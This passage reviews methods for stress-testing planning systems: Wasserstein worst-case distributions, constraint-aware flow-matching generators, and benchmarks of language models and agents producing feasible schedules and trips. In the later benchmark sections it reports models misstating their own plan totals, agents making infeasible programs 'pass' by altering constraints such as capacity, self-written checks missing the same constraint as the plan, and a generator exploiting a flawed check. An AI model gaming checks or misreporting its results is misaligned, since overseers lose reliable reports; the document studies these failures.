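where the minimum is over all ways of pairing a value X from P with a value Y from Q. If demand rises by 5 units every day, the distance is 5. If demand rises by 500 units on a random 1% of days and stays the same otherwise, the distance is at most 5. A Wasserstein set of radius 5 therefore includes both a small general increase and a rare enormous one.

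Suppose the shop orders 125.6 units, at an expected cost of 35.1 a day under the nominal distribution. Each missing unit costs 9 and each leftover unit costs 1, so moving demand by one unit changes the cost by at most 9. The adversary can move demand by r units on average, so the expected cost can't exceed 35.1 + 9r.

The adversary can reach this limit if demand has no upper bound. Demand exceeds the order on 10% of days, and adding 10r units on each of those days uses the whole radius, since 0.1 × 10r = r. Each added unit is one more missing unit, at a cost of 9, so the expected cost rises by 9r. The worst-case expected cost is therefore exactly 35.1 + 9r, which is 80.1 for r = 5 and 305.1 for r = 30.

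These figures are very cautious. A radius of 30 covers a rise in demand of 30 units every day, but that shift would cost the shop only about 99 a day. The worst case of 305.1 comes from adding 300 units on the busiest tenth of days. If the shop knows that demand can't exceed 200 units, the worst case at r = 30 drops to about 275, while at r = 5 it stays at 80.1.

The robust order is the same as the nominal one. With no upper bound on demand, the adversary adds 9r to the expected cost of any order quantity, so 125.6 is the best order at every radius. A testbed that ranked ordering policies by this worst-case cost would therefore reproduce the nominal ranking. For example, an order of 150 costs 15.3 a day more than an order of 125.6 both under the nominal distribution and in the worst case, even though 150 would be much better if demand rose by 30 units.

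Failure probabilities, by contrast, can rise sharply even when the radius is small. If the software fails when demand exceeds 174.4, the nominal failure probability is 0.01%. The adversary raises it by moving days with demand just below the limit to just above it. With a radius of only 0.1 units, far too small a change for the shop to notice in its average demand, the worst-case failure probability is about 0.57%, or 57 times the nominal value. Testers who certify a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 are therefore assuming that the nominal distribution is accurate to a small fraction of a unit.

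### Reading the worst case from past records

A real shop has past records rather than a known normal distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give each of the N records a probability of 1/N and build the Wasserstein set around the resulting distribution. They prove that, for many cost functions, searching through every distribution in the set reduces to a convex program of finite size. The shop's cost is the larger of two linear functions, one for leftovers and one for shortages, so its problem becomes a linear program.

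A related program finds the worst-case distribution, called the extremal distribution. It splits each past record into at most as many points as the cost function has pieces, which is two for the shop, and moves those points while keeping the average distance moved within the radius. If demand exceeded the order on only one of ten recorded days, the worst case at r = 5 can add 50 units to that day alone. This is useful for a stress test because a manager can judge whether the resulting scenario could happen.

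Sometimes there is no worst distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's example has a single past record at zero and a cost that is zero up to 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. With a radius of 5, the adversary can choose a value of 5,000 with probability 1 in 1,000, for an expected cost of 4.999. A value of 5 million with probability 1 in a million gives 4.999999. The expected cost approaches 5 but never reaches it, while the scenarios become less and less plausible. A worst distribution exists if the conditions have fixed limits and the cost function meets the theorem's other requirements, which is a good reason for a testbed to state the largest demand, delay or outage that it considers possible.

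Dai and colleagues also use such sets in an example with a plant and a distribution centre. The designer can require either the probability of a stockout or the CVaR of the backlog to stay below a limit under every distribution in the set. A limit on the CVaR restricts how bad the worst backlogs are as well as how common they are.

### Learning to generate worst cases

A worst-case distribution built from records consists of altered copies of those records, so testers can't draw new scenarios from it. In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a generator that produces new ones. Dai and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, rely on it when they argue that worst cases can now be computed for supply chains and power grids.

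The method replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. The adversary moves a record from x to v and gains the cost at v, minus (v − x)²/(2γ). A larger γ makes long moves cheaper. The algorithm begins with a copy of each record and then repeats three steps:

1. It moves each copy a little way in the direction that raises the cost net of the penalty.
2. It adjusts the decision model slightly to reduce the average cost on the moved copies.
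3. It trains a neural network to predict each copy's new position from the original record.

The trained network can turn new records into stress scenarios without repeating the search. An older approach takes more computation because it finds the best position for every copy before each adjustment of the model.

For the shop with an order of 125.6 and γ = 1, the adversary's best strategy is to add 9 units on any day with demand above 121.6 and subtract 1 unit on every other day. This raises the expected cost to about 46.5. The corresponding radius is about 3.5 in the Wasserstein-2 distance, which Cheng and colleagues use. This distance is the square root of the average squared move, so it gives more weight to rare long moves. Moving 1% of days by 500 units gives a value of 50, while moving every day by 5 units gives a value of 5. Under the plain distance that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn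 use, a radius of 3.5 would allow a worst-case cost of about 66.5. A radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also names the distance.

An algorithm that moves in small steps can miss the worst position. On a day with demand of 123, the shop has 2.6 units left over. Adding a little demand lowers the cost, so the algorithm moves the copy down to 122, where the cost minus the penalty is 3.1. At 132 the shop runs short and the cost minus the penalty is 17.1, but the algorithm never gets there because it would first have to cross a region of lower cost.

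Cheng and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a point where further small steps gain almost nothing, but that point may not be the worst case. One version of the proof assumes a condition that rules out this possibility, but the shop's problem doesn't satisfy it, and the result also requires a smooth cost function. The theory doesn't account for the error from using a finite number of records. A stress test based on this method can therefore show that a system does badly in some scenario, but a good result doesn't rule out a worse one within the same distance.

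The experiments use synthetic data and images. In the first, the researchers fitted a regression model to 200 two-dimensional points. With γ = 0.5, their algorithm reached the same solution as the older approach but needed 751 rounds of gradient calculations for the adversary instead of 1,078. The copies moved further from the original points as γ increased, as expected.

The researchers then trained image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 2,000 small colour photographs. They compressed each digit to 32 numbers and each photograph to 256, altered those numbers, and decoded the results into pictures. The training errors fell steadily. On images the network had not trained on, the decoded pictures changed gradually towards other classes, and the original classifier mislabelled some of them. For the digits, the paper shows the examples that changed most in five of the ten classes.

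These results suggest that the method works in hundreds of dimensions, but none of them comes from an operational system such as a warehouse or a grid. The evidence for the quality of the scenarios is also mostly visual, and a list of 256 demands and delivery times is much harder to judge by eye than a picture halfway between two digits. The method places no structural constraints on where a record may move, so it could turn a stock record that balances into one that doesn't. An operational testbed would have to combine the method with the constrained generators of the previous section, or repair each scenario afterwards.

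### Who chooses the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a formula for a radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. The formula assumes that extreme values are very unlikely and the records are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The radius shrinks as records accumulate, but slowly when there are many uncertain quantities. Halving it takes four times as many records with one uncertain quantity and 1,024 times as many with ten. Because the formula gives a larger radius than necessary, they recommend setting the radius by cross-validation (fitting on part of the records and testing on the rest) or by repeatedly resampling the records.

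Both approaches deal with the error from having too few records. They can't determine how much conditions will change, since a shop with a million records from calm years would get a radius close to zero. Dai and colleagues instead include the choice in a protocol with six steps:

1. Define the constraints that must always hold and the loss that matters.
2. Identify the plausible kinds of shift.
3. Choose the type of ambiguity set.
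4. Set its size using past periods of stress.
5. Adjust the balance between caution and ordinary performance.
6. Link alarms during operation to breaches of the worst-case bound.

For the fourth step, the shop could set the radius to the distance between its usual demand and its demand in the worst month on record. This is better than a guess, but it inflates the radius, because a single month's records would differ somewhat from the long-run distribution even if nothing had changed. The radius may also be too small, because the next crisis may be worse than any so far. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues call for stress distributions that are adverse but plausible and that go beyond typical history, so the shop can't choose the radius from past data alone.

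The units used to measure distance also matter. If demand and delivery times are both uncertain, someone has to decide whether a one-day delay counts as the same distance as one extra unit of demand or as fifty. That decision determines whether the adversary attacks through demand or through delays, and it is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of distance.

Dai and colleagues want operators to report nominal and worst-case results together, so that managers and regulators can see how cautious the design is. But their protocol doesn't specify who sets the radius, and a system's developer benefits from a small one. If the shop's owner permits a worst-case cost of 100 a day, the order of 125.6 passes at a radius of 7, where its worst-case cost is 98.1, but fails at 8, where it is 107.1. Testbed organisers should therefore fix the distance, the units and the limits on each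 quantity before anyone submits a system, and publish the worst-case cost over a range of radii.

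## Experiments on generators built to respect constraints

A flow-matching generator moves a random starting point to an output along directions that a neural network learned from real records. In experiments, its outputs often break constraints that every training record satisfies.

*Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (Huan, Boerma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple test in which each sample consists of 20 numbers whose squares must add up to at most 1, so the permitted region is a ball in 20 dimensions. The data form 20 clusters centred on the surface of the ball, and the researchers removed every point outside it before training. Plain flow matching still put 9.1% of its samples outside the ball.

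*Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) uses a harder task based on an equation for chaotic waves. Each sample gives the wave's height at 64 points in space and 64 in time, and passes if its mismatch with a numerical solver is below 0.033. The training samples came from the solver and had no mismatch, but only 14.2% of the samples from plain flow matching passed.

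### Training with a distance or a yes-or-no check

If developers can compute how far a sample lies from the permitted region, they can add that distance, multiplied by a weight, to the training loss. Training then includes generating complete samples and adjusting the network to bring them closer to that region.

Often the only available check is yes-or-no, such as a simulator that accepts or rejects a plan. The result doesn't show how to adjust the network during training, because a slight change to the network almost never changes the result. In the 2025 paper, Huan and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the velocity in the later part of each path. Some noisy paths end inside the region and some outside, and training makes the velocities on the successful paths more likely, as in reinforcement learning. The finished generator runs without the noise.

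The two papers report these results for the 20-dimensional ball. The last column gives the sliced Wasserstein distance from the data, a measure that compares two sets of samples along many one-dimensional directions and combines the results.

| Method | What it needs to know about the region | Samples outside | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | Nothing | 9.1% | 0.0087 |
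| Training with a distance | A distance to the region | 0.05% | 0.0086 |
| Training with noise | A yes-or-no check | 0.25% | 0.0132 |
| Primal-dual flow matching | A yes-or-no check | 0.25% | 0.0101 |
| Reflected flow matching | Its boundary | 0% | 0.0098 |
| Physics-constrained flow matching | A violation measure with derivatives | 0% | 0.0148 |
| Projected diffusion | The nearest permitted point | 0% | 0.0257 |

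A testbed that scored only fidelity or only violations would miss differences between these methods. Plain flow matching ranks second on fidelity, even though one in eleven of its samples is infeasible. Three methods tie on violations, but their distances from the data range from 0.0098 to 0.0257.

Reducing violations doesn't always lower fidelity. Adding a distance term to training reduced violations about 180-fold, and the samples stayed as close to the data as those from plain flow matching. Reflected flow matching, the method by Xie and colleagues that cancels outward velocities at the boundary, had no violations and lost little fidelity, so it is a strong choice when the constraint set is a ball. But it needs a known boundary, which a simulator that only accepts or rejects plans doesn't supply. In training with noise, raising the weight on the constraint reduced violations further but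 moved the samples away from the data.

The violation rates printed in the 2025 paper are ten times too high. Its table labels them as percentages, but one entry is 790.1, and the 2026 paper reports the same ball results with rates one-tenth as large. The figures here include that correction.

The test most like a stock balance requires each sample of ten numbers to satisfy one linear equation. A continuous generator almost never satisfies an equation exactly, so the researchers accepted any sample within 0.0005 of the surface the equation defines. With the plain generator, 79% of samples failed and the average distance from the surface was 0.00148. Training with a distance reduced these figures to 8.6% and 0.00021, and training with noise reduced them to 9.9% and 0.00023.

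The failure rate depends heavily on the tolerance. If the plain generator's errors follow a normal distribution, an assumption that closely reproduces the 79%, a tolerance of 0.005 would reduce its failure rate to about 0.7%. A developer could therefore meet a 1% limit by loosening the tolerance without changing the generator.

Both methods take longer to train because they have to generate whole samples to check where they end up. On the 20-dimensional ball, training took 10 minutes instead of 4. For handwritten digits whose strokes had to stay within a range of thickness, training with noise took 192 minutes instead of 64. This training cut violations to about a quarter but reduced fidelity. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images, rose from 6.2 to 10.8. With an easier requirement, at least 100 bright pixels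 per digit, violations fell to about an eighth with no loss of fidelity.

A generator trained against a yes-or-no check can also learn to exploit mistakes in the check. In another test, the generator had to alter images slightly so that a classifier mislabelled them. The classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.1% to 18.7%. But the check treated every altered image as still showing its original digit, and a few had changed, for example from a 1 into something like a 7. If the classifier labels that image a 7, it is arguably right, but the check counts the image as a success for the generator.

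### Training to a target rate

The weight on a constraint controls the violation rate only indirectly, so developers have to try several weights. Primal-dual flow matching lets them choose a target, such as 99% feasible samples, and adjusts the weight during training. It places the constraint on each sample, using the Lagrangian approach that Khalafi and colleagues applied to whole distributions.

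In theory, the best generator for a given target feasibility rate is a reweighted version of the data. Suppose that 96% of the records are feasible and the target is 99.5%. The best generator multiplies the probability of every feasible record by 99.5/96, or about 1.04, and that of every infeasible record by 0.5/4, or 0.125. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

To approximate this, Huan and colleagues train a second network to predict whether a half-generated sample will end up feasible. Its prediction changes smoothly with the sample, so it gives a direction for improving the sample, which a yes-or-no answer does not. The trainer alternates between updating this predictor and the generator, then draws fresh samples and measures what fraction are feasible. If that fraction is below the target, the trainer raises the weight on the constraint and continues.

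In a two-dimensional test with the percentages above, this method reached 99.5%, compared with 96.4% for plain flow matching. In the wave test, where the target was 98%, it raised the pass rate from 14.2% to 97.7%. The average mismatch fell less sharply, from 0.0409 to 0.0235. The plain samples exceeded the 0.033 limit only modestly on average, so the pass rates alone exaggerate the difference between the generators. The effect on fidelity was mixed. The researchers used two histogram errors to compare the waves' slopes and curvature with the data, and one fell from 0.0453 to 0.0269 while the other rose from 0.0087 to 0.0107.

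A second version of the wave test used training data with simulated gaps in sensor readings. The researchers replaced the value at every ninth position in space with an average of its neighbours and loosened the tolerance to 0.05. Only 39.5% of the training samples then passed. Plain flow matching trained only on the samples that passed produced feasible samples 33.2% of the time. Primal-dual flow matching, trained on all the samples, reached 90.5% against a target of 90%.

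However, the method isn't guaranteed to reach its target. It met a target of 99% for fingerprint images that had to have connected ridges. For molecules that had to obey the rules of chemical bonding, it reached 48.8% against a target of 60%, compared with 32.8% for plain flow matching. The accompanying theorem bounds the shortfall, but the bound depends on how well the networks learn, which developers don't know in advance. The predictor also needs enough feasible samples to learn from, so the method is a poor fit for constraints that a plain generator almost never satisfies.

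### Correcting the predicted result

*HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) corrects each sample during generation and leaves the trained network unchanged, so a developer doesn't have to retrain the generator when a constraint changes. At each correction, it adjusts a prediction of the final sample, because only the final sample has to satisfy the constraints. Many earlier methods instead push the partly generated sample into the permitted region at every step.

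Take a generator that produces loads for a van with a capacity of 110 units. The clock runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At time 0.4 the half-generated load is 50 and its velocity is 130. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary step. The load moves to 50 + 0.1 × 130 = 63, and the clock to 0.5.
2. It predicts the final load by continuing in a straight line at the velocity of the new position. If that is still 130, the prediction is 63 + 0.5 × 130 = 128.
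3. It looks for a feasible final load close to the prediction. The nearest one is 110, which is 18 units lower.
4. It multiplies this correction by the clock time and applies it to the current load. Half of 18 is 9, so the load moves from 63 to 54.

The next step starts from 54. The generator applies a larger share of each correction as time advances. At time 1 it applies the whole correction, so the output is the feasible load from the third step. The third step can also minimize a second quantity, such as the length of a robot's path, which the algorithm weighs against the distance from the prediction.

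Li and colleagues prove that, if the third step succeeds, the output satisfies the constraints whenever a feasible sample exists. For complicated constraints they use IPOPT, a general-purpose numerical solver, which stops once the remaining error is below a set tolerance. The guarantee therefore holds only to that tolerance, and only if the solver finds a feasible point.

One experiment tested HardFlow on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting six pillars or new obstacles that blocked many of the paths in the training data. Plain flow matching avoided collisions in 6% of 50 trials. Projecting at every step raised this to 46%, and projecting only in the later steps raised it to 76%. HardFlow avoided collisions in all 50 trials and needed 52.5 movements on average, compared with 67 for late projection. HardFlow took 0.19 seconds to generate a plan, compared with 0.06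 for plain flow matching.

In a maze with two added obstacles, plain flow matching was safe in 2% of trials, while HardFlow was again safe in all 50. The best alternative to HardFlow, which steers samples with a penalty, was safe in 88%. HardFlow took 4.1 seconds per plan, about 50 times as long as plain flow matching.

These are large improvements, but 50 trials without a collision are still compatible with a collision probability of almost 6% at 95% confidence. The tests count collisions in the simulated run, so a failure may occur because the generator produced an infeasible plan or because the robot departed from a feasible one. The robot can depart from its plan because the planner relies on a model of the robot's movement fitted to data. A testbed should check the plan and the run separately, because the two faults need different fixes.

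Neither test measures how far the plans moved from the data. The tests measure path lengths and task scores, which suit a robot that needs one good plan. A generator of stress scenarios also has to keep the variety of its training data, and a safe, short path doesn't show that it has.

In a third test, the generator had to control a simulated one-dimensional fluid while keeping its velocity within limits. Li and colleagues counted violations by trial, by time step and by point in space. HardFlow and four other methods had no violations on any of the three measures. Of these five, HardFlow used the least control energy and computing time.

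### One small push

*MintFlow* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also corrects samples without retraining, but is designed to change the path as little as possible. It first runs the generator to the end and measures how far the output misses the constraint. It then runs a related equation backwards to estimate how a small push at various earlier times would have changed the output. It picks a time when a small push is enough, with some preference for later times, and reruns the generator from there. The calculation treats the effect of the push as linear, so a small error usually remains. If the error is too large, the method repeats the procedure.

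One test uses handwritten digits with a required average brightness. Plain flow matching missed the required value by 0.28 on average and MintFlow by 0.00005. Two methods that project the finished image, ECI and physics-constrained flow matching, missed it by less than a hundred-billionth. But their FIDs were 1.9 and 1.7, about twice that of plain flow matching (0.88), while MintFlow's was 0.26.

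This is partly because the smallest change that corrects an image's average brightness is to add the same amount to every pixel, which turns a black background grey. MintFlow instead produced digits with thicker or thinner strokes. It took 6.7 seconds per image, compared with 5.1 for plain flow matching. D-Flow, which repeatedly optimises the random starting point, took 703 seconds and missed the required value by 0.05.

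The tests on physical systems show a different problem with projection, which is that an output can satisfy every listed constraint and still be wrong in ways the list doesn't cover. For the spread of heat along a ring, the constraints fixed the initial temperatures and required the total heat to stay constant. Park and colleagues also ran a numerical solver from each sample's own initial temperatures and compared the result with the rest of the sample. The two projection methods met the listed constraints almost exactly, but their error in this comparison was about 0.45, eight times that of plain flow matching (0.056). MintFlow's error was 0.012. Similarly, a projected stock record might balance perfectly but show unrealistic sales.

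Projection can even increase the violation it is meant to remove. In one test, each digit had to stay unchanged when a neural network compressed and reconstructed it. This constraint is highly nonlinear, and physics-constrained flow matching violated it by 0.10, compared with 0.0045 for plain flow matching. MintFlow reduced the error to 0.0027, which is still far from zero.

The trade-off also appears within MintFlow, which has a setting for how late the push comes. With a very late push, the correction approaches a projection of the finished sample, which can satisfy the constraint more closely but may take the sample further from the original distribution.

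### Choosing what to compare with

MintFlow modifies the output of plain flow matching, yet it gets better fidelity scores because of the reference distribution used to compute them. In the brightness test, Park and colleagues generated many plain samples, kept 2,000 that already had the required brightness, and used those as the reference instead of the plain generator's full output. Plain flow matching therefore loses fidelity for every infeasible sample, so a constrained method can beat it.

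This choice is sensible if the aim is to reproduce what rejection would give, but another choice can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, a van holds 110 units and the generator's loads have mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The Wasserstein distance to all the raw draws is 4.0 for projection and 10.2 for rejection, so projection looks better. The distance to only the feasible draws is 6.2 for projection and zero for rejection, which reverses the ranking.

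Park and colleagues use other references elsewhere. They compare samples from the physical tests with numerical solutions that have matching initial conditions, and repaired photographs with the originals. Each choice suits its task, but "fidelity" measures something different each time. If the training data contain errors, matching them closely isn't desirable. In the wave test with missing sensor readings, Huan and colleagues therefore reported the distance from both the damaged data and the clean originals. Testbed organisers should specify the reference before anyone submits a generator, or publish scores against more than one.

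### How close these tasks are to operations

None of the four papers generates stock records, delivery plans or power flows. The nearest equivalent is MintFlow's second physical system, in which a substance spreads along a line, reacts, and flows in or out at the two ends. At every moment, the total amount must equal the initial total plus what the reaction has added plus the net amount that has flowed in at the ends. This has the same form as a stock balance, with reactions and flows in place of deliveries and sales.

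Each sample has to meet 425 conditions, and its score is its largest violation after scaling. The average score was 1.9 for plain flow matching, 0.0003 for MintFlow and 0.000008 for the two projection methods. A sample with MintFlow's average score would pass at a tolerance of 0.001 but fail at 0.0001, while one with the projection methods' average would pass at both. A testbed should therefore publish the tolerance and the size of the violations next to every violation rate. If the method uses a solver, it should also publish the solver's tolerance.

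Operational problems add difficulties that this test lacks. MintFlow needs constraints that change smoothly with the sample, but a lorry either leaves or stays, and many products come in whole units. Park and colleagues leave constraints without derivatives to future work. A yes-or-no check can handle them if enough samples pass it during training. Operational problems can also be much larger. A grid with 100 nodes has 2,400 hourly real-power balances a day and as many for reactive power, and in a full model these equations are nonlinear. HardFlow can in principle pass them to a solver, but the maze timings are a poor guide to how long that would take.

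The ranking of methods also changes from task to task. Physics-constrained flow matching produced no violations on the 20-dimensional ball, but in the first wave test only 6% of its samples passed, compared with 14.2% for plain flow matching. The constrained method needs derivatives of the violation, and the solver in that test was assumed not to provide them. In all four papers, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the tasks and ran the competing methods. An operator who wants a generator for a warehouse can't infer from these comparisons which method would do best there.

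## Experiments on language models asked for feasible plans

A language model writes a plan as text, and nothing in that process ensures that quantities balance or that a schedule stays within its limits. The model usually gets the constraints from a written description, so it can misread them as well as break them. Researchers have tested models alone and with a solver, a program that searches for the best solution to a set of equations and inequalities and can often prove that no better one exists.

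### Two hundred tasks without a solver

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 planning tasks, 20 in each of ten fields. The models were GPT-5.2-pro, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from Google. An AI agent wrote the scenarios, and the researchers kept only those for which Gurobi, a commercial solver, could prove its solution optimal. Each model saw only the task description and the required answer format, and had one attempt without a solver or feedback.

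The benchmark counts a feasible answer as optimal if it is within 0.1% of the best possible cost or profit. GPT-5.2-pro had the highest rates, with 65.0% of its answers feasible and 30.5% both feasible and optimal. The lowest rates among the six models were 44.5% and 8.5%. Results differed much more between fields than between models, as these averages over the six models show. The last column gives the median distance from the optimum among feasible answers.

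| Field | Feasible | Feasible and optimal | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio choice | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
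| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0% | 7.04% |

The crew-assignment figure comes from one feasible answer in 120. With 20 tasks per field, each model's results are rough, since a model that fails all 20 could still have a true success rate of almost 14%.

### From a prompt to a score

In one facility-location task, a fictional company called RoadForge must choose which centres to open to supply car dealerships with parts. A shortened version of the prompt lists one dealership that needs 70 units and another that needs 60. The GearPoint centre can handle 500 units, at a fixed cost of $42,000 plus $3.60 per unit. Each dealership needs exactly one open centre within 50 distance units. GearPoint must stay open, two other centres cannot both operate, and opening ChromeCove requires opening PistonPort East.

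GearPoint is about 4.5 distance units from both dealerships, so it can serve them alone for 42,000 + 3.6 × 130 = $42,468. A checking program then scores an answer in four steps:

1. It reads the answer and looks for unknown names, negative quantities and missing fields.
2. It tests every constraint. An answer that opens ChromeCove but not PistonPort East fails here, whatever it costs.
3. It recalculates the total cost from the decisions and ignores the total that the model reported.
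4. It compares the recalculated cost with the proven optimum.

The third step is necessary because each model reported a wrong total on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but reported a total 2.3 times the true value. An agent that used such totals to choose between its draft plans could discard the better one.

The typical violation in facility location was going over budget by opening too many centres. Most answers were feasible, but none was optimal, and the closest came within 0.80% of the best cost. Tso and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of rules of thumb, such as opening cheap centres and assigning nearby customers to them. A mismatch between the prompt and the solver may also have contributed, since the prompt requires one centre per dealership but the paper's formulas allow demand to be split between centres. Splitting can be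 cheaper when capacity is tight, so a model that followed the prompt might have been unable to reach the reference cost.

Project planning raises a similar doubt. It accounts for 1,412 of the 4,314 violations in the experiment, and most of these are tasks given too little time. All six models made this error on nearly every project. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstand durations, but the results would look the same if the models and the checker counted days differently. A three-day task that starts on day 1 finishes on day 3 if the start and finish days both count, and on day 4 if the duration is the finish day minus the start day. Testbed organisers could find such problems by asking a few human planners to solve some tasks from the prompt alone.

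Other errors are harder to attribute to the prompt. In bin packing, models mostly erred by assigning items to bins that did not exist. In vehicle routing they often ignored delivery windows, and in shift scheduling they broke rules on rest between shifts.

### Agents that search for a trip

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, models that can call software tools and act on the results, on 281 tasks that involved planning trips to US national parks. Each agent talked to a traveller, played by GPT-5, who often revealed requirements gradually. The agent could search more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. About half the tasks needed only a hotel, while the hardest also needed a flight and a trail permit whose availability fixed the dates.

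The researchers enumerated the possible combinations for each task, so they knew every feasible plan and its rank. They counted a plan as optimal if it was among the best 5% or 10% of feasible plans. The leading commercial models produced feasible plans in 70–90% of tasks but optimal ones in only 20–60%, even though the traveller had explicitly asked for the best option, such as the cheapest.

The main reason was that agents stopped searching too early. In one conversation, the traveller wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone in August. GPT-5 tried midweek departures in early, mid and late August. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates and then proposed hotel nights that did not match the flights. The stronger models rarely misused the tools. GPT-5 made errors in 1.45% of its calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.51%.

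Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code that called the search tools raised its rate of top-10% plans from 57% to 66%. No tested model's results improved significantly when the traveller asked it to double-check without adding any information.

The simulated traveller may have caused some of the failures. Human reviewers checked 198 of its messages and found invented facts in 6.1% of them. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a conversation with five messages from the simulated traveller has about a 27% chance of including at least one message with an invented fact.

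### Why the bottlenecks differ

Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility is the main bottleneck, while Qin and colleagues find that it is optimality. The tools available to agents in Qin and colleagues' tests explain part of the difference. They help keep a plan feasible, because a hotel offer from a database exists and has a definite price, and a search filter can enforce a price limit. But an agent can't recommend the cheapest flight if it never retrieved it. In *ConstraintBench*, the model has all the facts from the start, and the difficulty is satisfying many connected limits at once without help.

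In *COMPASS*, agents also found fewer of the best plans when the traveller took more turns to reveal all the requirements, whereas *ConstraintBench* gives all the requirements in a single prompt.

The two studies also define "optimal" differently. *COMPASS* counts a plan as optimal if it ranks in the top 5% of feasible plans, while *ConstraintBench* requires a result within 0.1% of the best one. Suppose a trip has 2,000 feasible plans, the cheapest costs $1,000 and the hundredth cheapest costs $1,150. The $1,150 plan would be optimal in *COMPASS*, but only plans up to $1,001 would be optimal in *ConstraintBench*.

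That strict rule makes the conclusion about feasibility less clear. Of GPT-5.2-pro's 200 answers, 70 were infeasible, 69 were feasible but not optimal, and 61 were both feasible and optimal, so the two kinds of failure were about equally common. Across all six models, 553 of 1,200 answers were infeasible and 442 were feasible but not optimal. If an answer within 5% of the optimum is good enough, the 442 drops to 190, and feasibility is clearly the bigger problem. Many businesses would accept such a plan, so I would not dismiss the conclusion, but it depends on the tolerance.

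### Newer models, with and without a solver

*ConstraintBench* tested models from early 2026 and before. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models in August, some of them newer, on 1,132 scheduling tasks, again without a solver. GPT-5.5 gave feasible schedules for 55.9% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.7% for GPT-5.4. In job-shop scheduling, where jobs compete for machines, GPT-5.5 succeeded on at least 96% of tasks at every level of difficulty, while GPT-5.4 failed them all. But on the hardest single-mode project schedules, GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 4% of tasks.

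Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 49.0% in *ConstraintBench*, so a model's feasibility rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and settings used. Tso and colleagues gave their models a large reasoning budget, whereas Sharma and Sharma generally used default settings, and many of their problems had hundreds of constraints. They also found that rewording a problem reduced feasibility. Changing the order of the constraints had the clearest effect, although it leaves the problem unchanged. Testbed organisers should therefore present each problem in several versions.

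In solver-assisted planning, a model writes a program that describes the problem and a solver finds the schedule. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) compares this method with direct answers on 300 of the *SCHEDBench* tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 57.0% directly and 53.3% with a solver, a difference of 11 tasks that could be due to chance. With a solver, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.7%, far above their direct scores on the full set. The subset doesn't seem to be much easier than the full set, because GPT-5.5's direct score was about the same on both.

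The solver greatly helped the weaker planners but did not help the strongest one. The solver can satisfy every constraint in the program it receives, so the remaining failures must come from programs that misstate the problem, crash or run out of time. *ReLoop* (2026) similarly notes that solver feedback can reveal errors in the code but not a constraint that the model left out.

An agent's own checks may leave out the same constraint as its plan. *VERAS* (2026) gives the example of an agent that scheduled surgery in several operating rooms. Both its program and its checks ignored equipment shared between rooms, so the schedule could assign one device to two overlapping operations and still pass the agent's checks. An independent checker rejected the schedule. Checks written by the same model as the plan are vulnerable to this kind of error, so the checks should come from another source.

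### Repairing a program that has no solution

When a solver finds that a program has no solution because its constraints conflict, it can compute an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of conflicting constraints that would no longer conflict if any one were removed. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes OptiChat, an early system that combined this information with a language model.

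*ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tests such repairs on working programs that the researchers deliberately broke. Simchi-Levi also co-wrote the assured-autonomy agenda. In one example, minimum requirements of 60 and 50 units exceed the capacity of 100. The solver returns the conflicting constraints, the agent edits one, and the solver runs again. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can find faults in programs it wrote itself, which would be closer to practice.

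The main test had 450 linear programs with nine types of error. Of the 22 API models in the core comparison, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, each repairing 86.2% of the programs within five steps. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the 22, repaired 92.4%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 95.3% after training with rewards based on solver results. That training used errors generated for the same benchmark, so its lead may not carry over to other errors.

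An agent can repair a program without finding the cause of the conflict. GPT-5.2-chat repaired 81.8% of the programs within five steps but identified only 40.9% of the conflicting constraints. In the capacity example, the agent can make the program solvable by raising the capacity to 110. If the van holds only 100 units, the new program has a solution that nobody can carry out.

Rewriting the whole program is even riskier. In a test on programs with whole-number decisions, GPT-5.4's rewritten versions had a solution in 90% of cases but kept the correct objective in only 28.2%. A test that checked only whether the solver succeeded would have missed most of these failures. Ao and colleagues recommend editing individual constraints, which leaves the objective unchanged.

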